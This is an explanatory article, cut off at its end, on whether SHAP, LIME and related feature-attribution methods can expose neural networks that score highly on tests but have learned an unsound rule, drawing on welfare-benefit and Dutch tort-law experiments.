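# Can feature-attribution methods detect an unsound learned rationale, and when do they miss it?

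## What a sound rationale is and what attribution methods report

Feature-attribution methods help people examine a trained machine-learning model. For a single prediction, they give each input feature, such as an applicant's income or a word in a text, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. They are commonly used on neural networks, which often predict well without giving reasons. Two of the best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. Auditors use both to check what a model has learned by looking at which features score highest and judging whether those features should matter.

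A model can be accurate and rely on features that look right without having learned the right rule. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij studied small neural networks trained on a fictional welfare benefit whose rule they knew in full. Networks trained on 50,000 cases classified 99.8% of ordinary test cases correctly, and SHAP gave high scores to nearly all the features in the rule. But on test cases whose outcome depended on one particular condition of the rule, accuracy fell to about 60%.

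Attribution scores sometimes reveal an unsound rationale. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to the atheism class.

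### Rationales and how they go wrong

*Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) defines a rationale as "the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied". A neural network contains no written rule, so its rationale is the rule that describes its behaviour. The rationale is sound if it matches the domain's intended decision rule and unsound otherwise. A model with an unsound rationale can still be very accurate on a test set that contains few of the cases that would expose it.

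Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose yearly income is at least three times their yearly repayments and who have not defaulted on a debt in the past five years. A model trained on the bank's past decisions might not use the default record. The record is then a missing feature, meaning one that the intended rule needs but the model does not use. If almost every past applicant with a default also had too little income, people might not notice the omission, because the income condition alone would give the right answer for those applicants.

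The model might instead use income and repayments but approve anyone whose income is twice the repayments. Income and repayments are then misused features, which the rule requires but the model uses incorrectly. The model might also mark down applicants from certain postcodes. Postcode is then a spurious feature, which the model uses but the rule does not. A model can make all of these errors at once. Misuse is the most difficult for an auditor, because the model depends on exactly the features it should.

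### What goes in and what comes out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a general definition that covers the common methods. An attribution method is a function $\Phi(f, \mu, x)$ of the model $f$, the case $x$ whose prediction needs explaining, and a baseline $\mu$, the reference case or body of data against which the method measures contributions. For a model with a single output, it returns one score per feature. A positive score means the feature pushed the output up relative to the baseline, and a negative score means it pushed the output down. The intended rule is not among the inputs, so whoever reads the scores has to supply it.

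The baseline matters because a feature's contribution is measured by comparison with it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists the usual choices: a case with every feature set to zero, the average case, or cases drawn from the training data. For images, an all-black picture is common. Some methods, such as the plain gradient, use no baseline.

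### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. In feature attribution, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. The method reveals a case's features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

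To do this it needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the expected output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, define it as

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

the average output over cases that share $x$'s values on the features in $S$. In practice most SHAP software assumes that the features are independent and fills in the unknown ones with values from the baseline data. When features correlate, the two versions give different scores. The Shapley value of feature $i$, in a model with a set $N$ of $d$ features, is

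$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in expected output when feature $i$ is added to the known features $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

A small case can be worked by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula $f = 10 + 2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debts}$, both in thousands of pounds. The average applicant earns 30 and owes 10. The applicant in question earns 40 and owes 4, and scores 10 + 80 − 12 = 78. The value function takes four values:

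- with nothing known, 10 + 60 − 30 = 40;
- with only income known, 10 + 80 − 30 = 60;
- with only debts known, 10 + 60 − 12 = 58;
- with both known, 78.

Two features allow two orders, each with weight one half.

| Order of revealing | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debts | 60 − 40 = 20 | 78 − 60 = 18 |
| Debts, then income | 78 − 58 = 20 | 58 − 40 = 18 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 18 |

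Debts receive a positive score even though debt lowers the formula's result, because this applicant owes less than the average. Both orders agree because the formula is additive: the effect of income does not depend on debts. For such a model each score is simply the feature's weight times its distance from the average, here 2 × (40 − 30) and −3 × (4 − 10). (The corollary in which Lundberg and Lee state this gives the starting value as the constant in the formula, here 10. The sum only works if one starts from the average output, 40.)

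The two scores add up to 38, which is the applicant's 78 minus the average of 40. This property is completeness. In the notation of Bilodeau and colleagues, a method is complete if, for every model, baseline and case,

$$\sum_j \Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = f(x) - E_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)].$$

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that complete methods can be a poor guide to how a model responds when a feature changes.

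When features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another, a feature's contribution can depend on the order in which features are changed from their baseline values to their actual ones. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), the feature changed first adds 0 and the feature changed second adds 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1. The model and the prediction are the same in both calculations. The score of 0 does not mean that the model ignores $x_1$, since the output would drop from 1 to 0 if $x_1$ dropped from 1 to 0.

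Exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets of features, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. SHAP is therefore a collection of approximations and shortcuts, some for particular types of model.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe for texts and images, the procedure runs as follows:

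1. Describe the case as a list of components that are present, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many perturbed copies, each with a random selection of components switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy $z$ a weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
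5. Fit a linear model $g$ with only a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted outputs, and report the coefficients as scores.

Formally, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$. The term $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the weighted squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z'$ is the on-off list for copy $z$.

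The scores describe the linear stand-in, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits the model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, and they suggest reporting how well the stand-in matches the model on the perturbed copies. LIME is closely related to SHAP. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual weights, chosen by rule of thumb, do not generally produce Shapley values, but that a different weighting in the same kind of regression does. They named the resulting method Kernel SHAP.

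### Gradients and integrated gradients

For models with smooth outputs, attribution can use the gradient $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which takes less computation than Shapley values. The gradient is the model's slope at a point, or how fast the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly. In the lender's formula, it is 2 for income and −3 for debts, regardless of the applicant. The Shapley values of 20 and 18 instead describe one applicant's distance from the average.

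But a model can be flat at the input being explained. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the output differs from its value at $x = 0$ and $x$ is the only feature.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline case $b$ to the case $x$. Write $p(t) = b + t\,(x - b)$ for the point that lies a fraction $t$ of the way along the line. The score of feature $i$ is then

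$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(p(t)\bigr)\, dt.$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in output. Integrated gradients are complete in general. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations along the line are enough to approximate the integral.

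Two complete methods can divide the same total differently. For the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and a case of (1, 3), integrated gradients assign the whole total to $x_1$, which sets the output because it is smaller. Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Disagreement is common on real models too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

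### From single cases to bar plots

All the scores so far are local, meaning that they concern one prediction. An auditor usually wants to know about the model as a whole. SHAP's standard answer is global importance, which the software's documentation page, SHAP's *bar plot*, defines as the mean absolute SHAP value of a feature over the given cases:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j^{(k)}\bigr|.$$

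The bar plot shows one bar per feature, longest at the top. Global importance averages the absolute values of the scores because positive and negative scores would otherwise cancel. For example, a second applicant to the lender, with an income of 20 and debts of 16, has scores of −20 and −18. Over the two applicants, the plain averages are zero, while the global importances are 20 and 18.

The averaged bars, however, no longer show direction, and they do not distinguish a feature that matters a little to everyone from one that matters a great deal to a few. A feature that scores 50 for one applicant in a hundred and 0 for the rest has a bar of length 0.5, the same as a feature that scores 0.5 for everyone. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports that blood protein had low global importance in a model of mortality risk, but that such features can be among the most important for a particular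 person.

### Faithful to the model, or faithful to the rule

Readers of attribution scores often confuse whether the scores are faithful to the model, meaning they correctly describe what it does, with whether the model is faithful to the intended rule. If postcode gets a high score in the bank's model, the model may be using postcode, or the score may be an artefact of the method.

When an attribution looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. A popular test of an attribution method is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the model's output drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may drop only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method, so they turned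 to axioms such as completeness.

Steging and colleagues chose SHAP and LIME for their fidelity to the model, but even perfect fidelity would not settle whether the model learned the correct rule. In the bank example, let the output be 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. An applicant with an income of 40 and repayments of 10 gets the loan, while the baseline applicant, with an income of 24 and repayments of 15, does not. Neither has ever defaulted. The features are changed one at a time from the baseline applicant's values to the other applicant's. Under the correct rule, which requires an income of three times the repayments, the loan is granted only after both income and repayments have changed, so the feature changed second gets all the credit. Under the faulty rule, which requires only twice the repayments, either change is enough, so the feature changed first gets all the credit. Averaged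 over the two orders, income and repayments score one half each under both rules.

These scores are exact Shapley values, and they are identical for a sound model and an unsound one, even though the two models disagree about an applicant with an income of 25 and repayments of 10. To catch the error, an auditor has to know the intended rule and compare the model's decisions with it. Steging and colleagues therefore used artificial decisions generated by a rule they had written down.

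## A test case in which the intended rule is known

The rule that Steging and colleagues used comes from an older experiment, reported in Bench-Capon's *Neural Networks and Open Texture* (1993). It concerned open-textured legal questions, where the law leaves the exact limits of a concept unsettled. A neural network learns from past cases and their outcomes, so it might decide such questions without anyone first having to analyse the concept. Bench-Capon asked whether networks would classify cases correctly and whether they would do so on acceptable grounds, which matter in law because a decision needs a justification.

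Bench-Capon invented a welfare benefit, wrote down its conditions, and used a program to generate applicants with the correct answer for each. Real cases would not have let him judge a network's rationale, because nobody can state the intended rule in an open-textured area. Inventing the rule also let him produce cases with whatever properties a test required. The benefit's conditions are exact, so it is open-textured only to someone who sees the cases and not the rule. Bench-Capon ran similar experiments with blurred boundaries and got broadly the same results.

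### The welfare benefit

The benefit covers a pensioner's expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant must meet all six conditions.

| Condition | Features | Random applicants who fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men) | age, gender | 62% |
| 2. Paid contributions in at least four of the last five years | five yes-no features | 81% |
| 3. Is the patient's spouse | one yes-no feature | 50% |
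| 4. Is not absent from the UK | one yes-no feature | 50% |
| 5. Has less than £3,000 in capital | capital | 70% |
| 6. Lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient | distance, patient type | 50% |

The percentages follow from the feature values Steging and colleagues used when they repeated the experiment. Age and distance ranged from 0 to 100, and capital from £0 to £10,000, with every value equally likely.

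The conditions use 12 features. Bench-Capon added 52 noise features that have no effect on eligibility, giving each network 64 inputs. He wanted to see whether irrelevant facts would do any harm, because the simplest way to build such a system is to feed in every available fact.

In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues rank the conditions by how hard they expected a network to find them. They rank the spouse condition easiest because it depends on a single yes-no feature, and pensionable age and distance hardest because both involve interactions between features. Gender matters only for applicants aged 60 to 64. The effect of distance depends on whether the patient is an in-patient or an out-patient. Living 70 miles away disqualifies the spouse of an in-patient but meets the distance condition for the spouse of an out-patient.

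### High accuracy with two conditions missing

Bench-Capon trained his networks on 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. He divided the 1,200 ineligible applicants into six groups of 200, made each group fail a different condition, and gave their remaining features random values. Because of the random values, an ineligible applicant usually fails several conditions. Steging and colleagues, who call this type A data, count 4.1 on average.

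Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (units between the inputs and the output). They correctly classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new type A cases, respectively. He thought this accuracy might be acceptable even in a legal application.

To see how the networks treated age, he then created applicants who met every other condition, varied their age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, and plotted the output for men and for women. An output of 1 means entitled and 0 means not entitled, so a correct plot would stay at 0 and jump to 1 at age 60 for women and 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave outputs close to 1 even for very young applicants, and gender made no difference. The network with three hidden layers responded to age and gender, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women were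 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three on ordinary cases, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have rejected the only network that used age.

Bench-Capon did the same for distance. The plots for all three networks were flat lines close to 1, so the networks in effect treated every applicant as meeting the distance condition.

The networks could still reach 99% because most applicants designed to fail one condition also fail others. Bench-Capon's explanation assumes that a condition with random values fails half the time. Suppose a network applies only the spouse condition and treats the other five as met. It correctly refuses the 200 applicants designed to fail that condition and about half of the other 1,000, who also happen not to be spouses. That is 700 of the 1,200 ineligible applicants. If the network applies two conditions, it refuses 400 applicants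 by design, half of the remaining 800, and then half of the 400 still left, or 1,000 in total. With four conditions, the total is 800 + 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 = 1,175. The network wrongly accepts only 25 ineligible applicants and correctly accepts all 1,200 eligible ones, so it classifies about 98.95% of the 2,400 cases correctly.

In general, a network that applies $k$ of the six conditions wrongly accepts

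$$m(k) = \frac{200\,(6-k)}{2^k}$$

applicants. There are $200(6-k)$ applicants designed to fail one of the conditions it leaves out, and each has a chance of $1/2^k$ of meeting all the conditions it applies.

Bench-Capon checked this explanation with a second kind of test data, which Steging and colleagues call type B. Half the applicants are again eligible, but each ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition. A network that ignores that condition therefore can't use the others to reject the applicant. The table gives the accuracy predicted by arithmetic for both kinds of data.

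| Conditions applied | Type A cases correct | Type B cases correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 99.0% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

On type B cases, the three networks scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. The large drop supports the masking explanation. But a network that had fully learned the other four conditions would score 83.3%, so these networks cannot have learned those four completely either.

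In *Responsible AI*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, Rijsbosch (2021) tested this by repeating the experiment with a separate test set for each condition. Networks trained on type A data again scored over 98% on type A cases. They scored around 86% on spouse and absence, the two easiest conditions, and below 80% on the others, including 50% on distance. Rijsbosch suggests that the networks may have learned a pattern other than the rule. One possibility is that they add up weak evidence. Eligible applicants fail no conditions and ineligible ones usually fail about four, so a network could refuse applicants who fail several conditions but accept many who fail only one.

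### Training on cases that fail one condition

Bench-Capon next trained new networks on type B data. The one with three hidden layers never got much above 80%. The other two scored 97.91% and 98.08% on type B cases, and their plots were much closer to the rule. Women now qualified at about 45 and men at about 50, which is 15 years too early for both, but the five-year gap is correct. The distance plot showed opposite effects for in-patients and out-patients, although the network still accepted both at 40 miles.

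On type A cases, the network with one hidden layer scored 99.25%, the same as its predecessor trained on type A data. The usual accuracy test could not distinguish a network that ignored age and distance from one that used both roughly as intended. Bench-Capon concluded that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale".

Whether this would happen with real claims depends on which type of data they resemble. Bench-Capon thought type B more likely, because people tend to apply for a benefit only if they might get it, so those who are refused would fail only one or two conditions. He added that this requires claimants to understand the rules reasonably well. Steging and colleagues consider type A more realistic because the experimenter controls very little of it. Neither argument is based on real claims. Someone who does not know the conditions also cannot tell which type of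 data a network was trained on.

### Dedicated test sets

Bench-Capon judged the two difficult conditions by looking at plots. Steging and colleagues measured them with a dedicated test set for each. They compare this to unit testing in software, where a programmer checks one component at a time against known answers. To test a condition, they generate applicants who meet the other five and vary the features in that condition across their range. The correct answer then depends only on the condition being tested, so a network can score well only if it has learned that condition.

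The Age-Gender set has 40,000 cases. Ages are multiples of five, and each combination of age and gender occurs 1,000 times. The other features take random values that satisfy the remaining conditions. Of the 40 combinations, 17 (42.5%) are eligible. The Patient-Distance set is the same size and varies distance and patient type. Exactly half of its cases are eligible, because at any distance the spouse is eligible for only one of the two patient types.

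Steging and colleagues used modern software to train networks with the same three architectures as Bench-Capon's. They used training sets of 2,400 cases, as he had, and also of 50,000, in case his networks had been trained on too little data. They repeated the process 50 times, generating new data each time. The table gives the average percentage of cases that their networks with one hidden layer classified correctly.

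| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-Gender | Patient-Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2,400 cases | 98.97 | 72.39 | 52.14 | 50.05 |
| B, 2,400 cases | 96.13 | 90.51 | 86.40 | 85.77 |
| A, 50,000 cases | 99.80 | 80.98 | 60.22 | 64.44 |
| B, 50,000 cases | 99.64 | 98.53 | 98.51 | 97.17 |

Scores on type A cases range only from 96% to nearly 100%, and the network with the highest score does badly on both dedicated sets. The results for the small training sets are close to Bench-Capon's from 1993, although training on type B data helped less than it did for him.

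The baseline for the dedicated scores is what a network could get without using the condition. On Patient-Distance, this is 50%, the score of any constant answer. Networks trained on 2,400 type A cases averaged 50.05%, with a standard deviation of only 0.09 points over the 50 runs, so practically all of them ignored the condition. With 50,000 cases the average rose to 64.44%, so these networks responded to distance and patient type but often gave the wrong answer.

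On Age-Gender, always answering "ineligible" scores 57.5%. The networks trained on 2,400 type A cases scored 52%, and those trained on 50,000 scored 60%. A network could get either score while accepting most people. Accepting everyone scores 42.5%, and refusing people who are too young raises the score. If the 20 ages in the set run from 5 to 100, as the proportion of eligible cases implies, a network that put pensionable age at 20 for both sexes would score 57.5%, and one that put it at 25 would score 62.5%. A score of 60% is therefore compatible with a network that grants pensions to people in their twenties. The score alone cannot show which mistakes a network makes, but Steging and colleagues also plotted the outputs.

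Adding layers did not solve the problem. After training on 50,000 type A cases, the networks with two and three hidden layers scored about 65% on Age-Gender and between 64% and 67% on Patient-Distance. Changing the training data to 50,000 type B cases helped far more, and the plots then turned at the correct ages, 60 for women and 65 for men.

Twenty times as much type A data helps so little because masking is even stronger than Bench-Capon assumed. He supposed that each condition fails half the time, but with the ranges that Steging and colleagues used, random applicants fail the contribution condition 81% of the time and the capital condition 70%. An applicant designed to fail on age or distance then has a 1.4% chance of meeting all of conditions 2 to 5. A network that applied those four conditions perfectly and ignored age and distance would classify 99.77% of type A cases correctly, and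 the networks trained on 50,000 cases scored 99.80%. Learning the age and distance conditions could hardly improve a network's accuracy on its training data, so training provided little signal for learning them.

Results from a simplified version of the benefit support this account. Steging and colleagues removed the noise features and conditions 2 to 5, which left only pensionable age and distance. A network that used age alone would now get only about 90% of type A cases right. Networks with one hidden layer trained on 50,000 type A cases scored 99.68% on Age-Gender and 97.75% on Patient-Distance. The simplified task is also easier in other ways, such as having four inputs instead of 64, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of masking. But the type B results in the full version show that networks of this size can learn both conditions with all the noise present.

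Masking also occurs outside neural networks. Steging and colleagues describe an earlier program that searched for explicit rules in Bench-Capon's data. Its rules were reportedly very accurate, but none included the contribution condition.

### Dutch tort law

The welfare benefit is fictional, and its designer chose its conditions partly to be difficult. Steging and colleagues therefore tried the same approach on part of the Dutch Civil Code. Articles 6:162 and 6:163 determine when a person who commits a wrongful act must repair the damage. The act must have caused damage, be unlawful, and be imputable to the person. The norm the person broke must also exist to protect against that kind of damage. An act is imputable if it results from the person's fault, or from a cause for which the person is answerable by law or common opinion.

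Steging and colleagues expressed the rule with 10 yes-no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases. A duty to repair exists in 112 of them. They trained networks on 500 cases, half with a duty and half without, and tested them on new sets with the same balance. The networks classified between 98.2% and 99.0% of cases correctly.

The dedicated test set for imputability contains the 128 cases that meet all the other conditions. In 16 of these the act is not imputable, so there is no duty to repair and the correct output is 0. The networks with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875 on those 16 cases, so they wrongly predicted a duty to repair in most of them.

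This is harder to see from accuracy on the dedicated set, which was between 91% and 94%, because always answering "duty to repair" would already score 87.5%. Steging and colleagues interpret the average output of 0.875 as an error in 87.5% of the non-imputable cases. Their accuracy figure for the same networks, 91.45%, implies errors in about 68% of those cases. The two error rates do not match, but either one indicates that the networks largely ignored imputability.

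The ordinary test missed it because only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty fail on imputability alone. These cases make up less than 1% of a test set in which half the cases have no duty, so a network could ignore imputability and still score about 99%. A training set of 500 would contain about four of them. When Steging and colleagues trained on 5,000 cases, enough to cover nearly every combination, the networks with one and two hidden layers scored 100% on every test.

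The gap can also be much smaller. In *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij generated cases under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Their version of the rule has 32 yes-no features grouped into five issues, and a violation requires all five. They scored networks by the correlation between the networks' answers and the correct ones, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Networks trained on 5,000 cases scored 99.49 on ordinary tests. On test sets dedicated to each issue, they scored 99.8 or more for the three simple issues, but 93.09 and 94.94 for the two complex ones. Training on cases in which at most one issue failed raised those two scores to 98.34 and 99.08.

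## What SHAP and LIME reported on the same networks

An auditor without dedicated test sets might judge a network by which features it relies on. Bench-Capon tried a version of this in 1993. Steging and colleagues did so again in 2021, using SHAP and LIME on networks whose faults they already knew from the dedicated tests.

### The reversed network of 1993

Bench-Capon trained a network in reverse, with the outcome as its only input and the 64 features as its outputs. He expected a feature with no bearing on eligibility to come out near 0.5, so he ranked the features by their distance from 0.5.

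| Feature | Rank | Output | Average among eligible applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 1 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Absent from the UK | 2 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Five contribution years | 3, 5 to 8 | 0.797 to 0.920 | 0.83 |
| Capital | 4 | 0.118 | 0.15 |
| Age | 9 | 0.779 | 0.81 |
| Noise feature 8 | 10 | 0.776 | 0.5 |
| Noise feature 16 | 11 | 0.720 | 0.5 |
| Gender | 12 | 0.354 | 0.5 |
| Patient type | below 12 | 0.409 | 0.5 |
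| Distance | below 12 | 0.56 | 0.5 |

(The last column is not Bench-Capon's. It follows from the feature ranges that Steging and colleagues used later, scaled to run from 0 to 1.)

Ten of the 12 relevant features were in the top 12, and Bench-Capon found the list fairly encouraging. But two noise features ranked above gender, and distance and patient type were absent. He did not count their absence against the method, because eligible applicants can live at any distance and have a spouse of either patient type, as long as the combination is right. Steging and colleagues conclude that even a network that had learned the distance condition perfectly would give about 0.5 for both features when reversed. We therefore can't infer from their absence whether the classifier used them.

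A bigger problem, suggested by the last column of the table, is that the ranking may describe the eligible applicants and not the classifier. A network that sees only the outcome and is trained to reduce squared error does best by outputting each feature's average among applicants with that outcome. Most of Bench-Capon's values are close to those averages. The two noise features are not, which suggests that the network had learned the averages only roughly. Age ranks ninth, although his classifiers with one and two hidden layers accepted applicants of almost any age. Type A and type B data contain the same kind of eligible applicants, so the method should give much the same ranking for both, however differently the classifiers trained on them behave.

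### The design of the 2021 study

SHAP and LIME avoid this problem because they run the classifier itself. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues applied them to the networks from their dedicated tests. These networks covered 12 scenarios, which combined three architectures, two types of training data and two training set sizes.

Steging and colleagues computed SHAP scores for each network on 500 test cases and plotted the 20 features with the highest global importance. The test cases were always type A, even when the network had trained on type B data. LIME has no procedure for combining explanations of single cases, so they looked at ten LIME explanations per scenario, 120 in all. They published plots for the networks with one hidden layer and report similar results for the others.

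The researchers expected a network with a sound rationale to have high scores for the 12 relevant features and low scores for the 52 noise features. They set no numerical cut-off for "high", so they judged the plots by eye.

### One applicant

Steging and colleagues begin with one applicant, a woman past pension age (84 in their table, 88 in their text). She has paid four of the five contributions, is in the UK and has £1,569 in capital. Her husband, the patient, is an out-patient at a hospital 74 miles from her home. She meets all six conditions, and the network trained on 50,000 type A cases correctly accepted her.

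LIME and SHAP both gave high scores to most of the relevant features. The unpaid contribution was the only feature that noticeably counted against her, which makes sense. Gender, patient type and distance scored low. Gender should score low, because it makes no difference at her age. Steging and colleagues say the other two scored low because the distance condition was hard to learn.

Those two scores could have given an auditor good reason to suspect the network from this one explanation, if the auditor knew the rule and had worked out what scores to expect. In a network that applied the six conditions exactly, with random applicants as the baseline, distance and patient type would each have a Shapley value about 86% as large as that of the spouse feature. Half of random applicants meet the spouse condition and half meet the distance condition, so the two conditions matter about equally.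 Distance and patient type share the credit for the distance condition, but that credit tends to come late in the order in which features are revealed, when more of the other conditions are already known to hold and the output can rise further.

### The four bar plots

The averages over 500 cases looked different. The table shows what Steging and colleagues report about the plots alongside the percentage of Patient-Distance tests that the same kind of network got right.

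| Training data | Distance | Patient type | Gender | Patient-Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2,400 cases | level with noise | not in top 20 | not in top 20 | 50.05 |
| B, 2,400 cases | high | high | low | 85.77 |
| A, 50,000 cases | high | high | low | 64.44 |
| B, 50,000 cases | high | high | above noise | 97.17 |

In the SHAP plot for the network trained on 2,400 type A cases, ten of the 20 features shown were relevant. A random ranking of all 64 features would put fewer than four relevant ones in the top 20 on average, so SHAP was detecting features the network used. The plot also exposed the fault, because patient type was missing and distance scored no higher than noise. This is consistent with the network's chance-level result on the Patient-Distance tests.

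Gender was also missing, but this is weak evidence of an unsound rationale, because gender affects eligibility at only five of the 101 possible ages and so would score low even in a perfect network.

A network of the same size, trained on the same number of type B cases, had high SHAP scores for both distance and patient type. SHAP can therefore register these features when a network uses them, so their absence from the other plot is evidence that the other network was not using them. This makes the SHAP result stronger evidence than the gap in Bench-Capon's list.

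But the detection was incomplete. The same kind of network had also done badly on the Age-Gender tests, yet Steging and colleagues do not list age among the features with suspiciously low scores in that plot. An auditor would have rejected the network for ignoring distance but might have believed that it handled age correctly.

With 50,000 type A cases, the warning disappeared. Distance and patient type now had high scores, and the noise features had lower scores than before. Gender was the only relevant feature with a low score, which could be explained without an unsound rationale. These networks still did badly on both dedicated test sets.

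The network trained on 50,000 type B cases, which had nearly learned the rule, produced the plot closest to the ideal. Steging and colleagues write that its scores resemble those of the smaller type A network, but they probably meant the smaller type B network, with which they compare it in the next sentence. In slides for a seminar at Imperial College London in October 2022, Steging reported that 11 of the 12 relevant features had high scores after the original training, and all 12 did after training on tailored data. The exception after the original training was gender, the only feature whose low score an auditor would have excused.

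Steging and colleagues concluded that SHAP and LIME can expose an unsound rationale but cannot guarantee that a rationale is sound. They wrote that it is "possible to know what is important without knowing why". They also claimed that nobody could have recognised the larger type A network as unsound from its SHAP and LIME explanations alone.

### How far the result reaches

The high SHAP scores for distance and patient type in that network's plot were correct, because the network did use both features. Steging and colleagues link the higher scores to the improved test result. However, the network used the features incorrectly, and a bar plot of average absolute scores does not show that.

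The claim that SHAP and LIME explanations could not have revealed the fault is therefore too strong. SHAP scores every feature in every case, but the bar plot shows only an average for each feature. Steging and colleagues could have plotted the distance scores separately for in-patients and out-patients to see whether the direction of the effect reversed, as the rule requires, but they do not report doing so. Their 84-year-old applicant had low scores for both features under the same kind of network, so at least one of their own explanations contained a hint of the fault that was not visible in the average.

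Steging and colleagues' choice of test cases also made detection harder. About 250 of the 500 type A cases were ineligible, and about 42 of those were designed to fail the distance condition. Given the feature ranges they report, each of the 42 had roughly a 0.5% chance of meeting the other five conditions. The expected number of applicants who failed on distance alone was about 0.2, so the sample probably had none. The expected number who failed exactly one of the six conditions was about two.

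SHAP partly makes up for this because it evaluates the network on mixtures of a case and the baseline data. For an eligible applicant, some of these mixtures satisfy every other condition while distance varies, as in the dedicated test set. But they are a small part of the average, because distance comes last among the 12 relevant features in only one of every 12 orders. In most other orders, some of the remaining conditions are still uncertain when distance is revealed. Explaining cases from the dedicated sets would have given much more weight to comparisons where only distance varies. It is unknown whether the resulting plots would have exposed the larger type A network, but others could test this, since Steging and colleagues have published the code that generates the data.

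The more general conclusion does not depend on any of this. It needs only one network with high accuracy, a plausible bar plot and an unsound rationale, such as the network trained on 50,000 type A cases. The detection in the smaller network also holds, provided the reader knows that distance and patient type should matter. A reader who did not know the rule would have seen spouse, absence, capital and contributions near the top of the plot and had no reason to look for anything else.

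### A replication and a second benefit

Rijsbosch also ran SHAP on a network with three hidden layers, trained on 2,400 type A cases of the welfare benefit. Distance and patient type again appeared to be unused, and at least one noise feature had more influence than either. After training on type B data, both features had clear scores. SHAP thus detected the unsound rationale in a different implementation as well, but this is not an independent replication, because Steging supervised Rijsbosch's thesis and Verheij was its second assessor.

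Rijsbosch then tested a more realistic example, Dutch childcare benefit, and simplified its main conditions to six. Among other things, an applicant needs Dutch nationality or a residence permit, and a contract with a childcare centre for a minimum number of hours at a minimum hourly rate. Rijsbosch trained the networks on 28,000 generated cases, each with 15 relevant features and 85 noise features.

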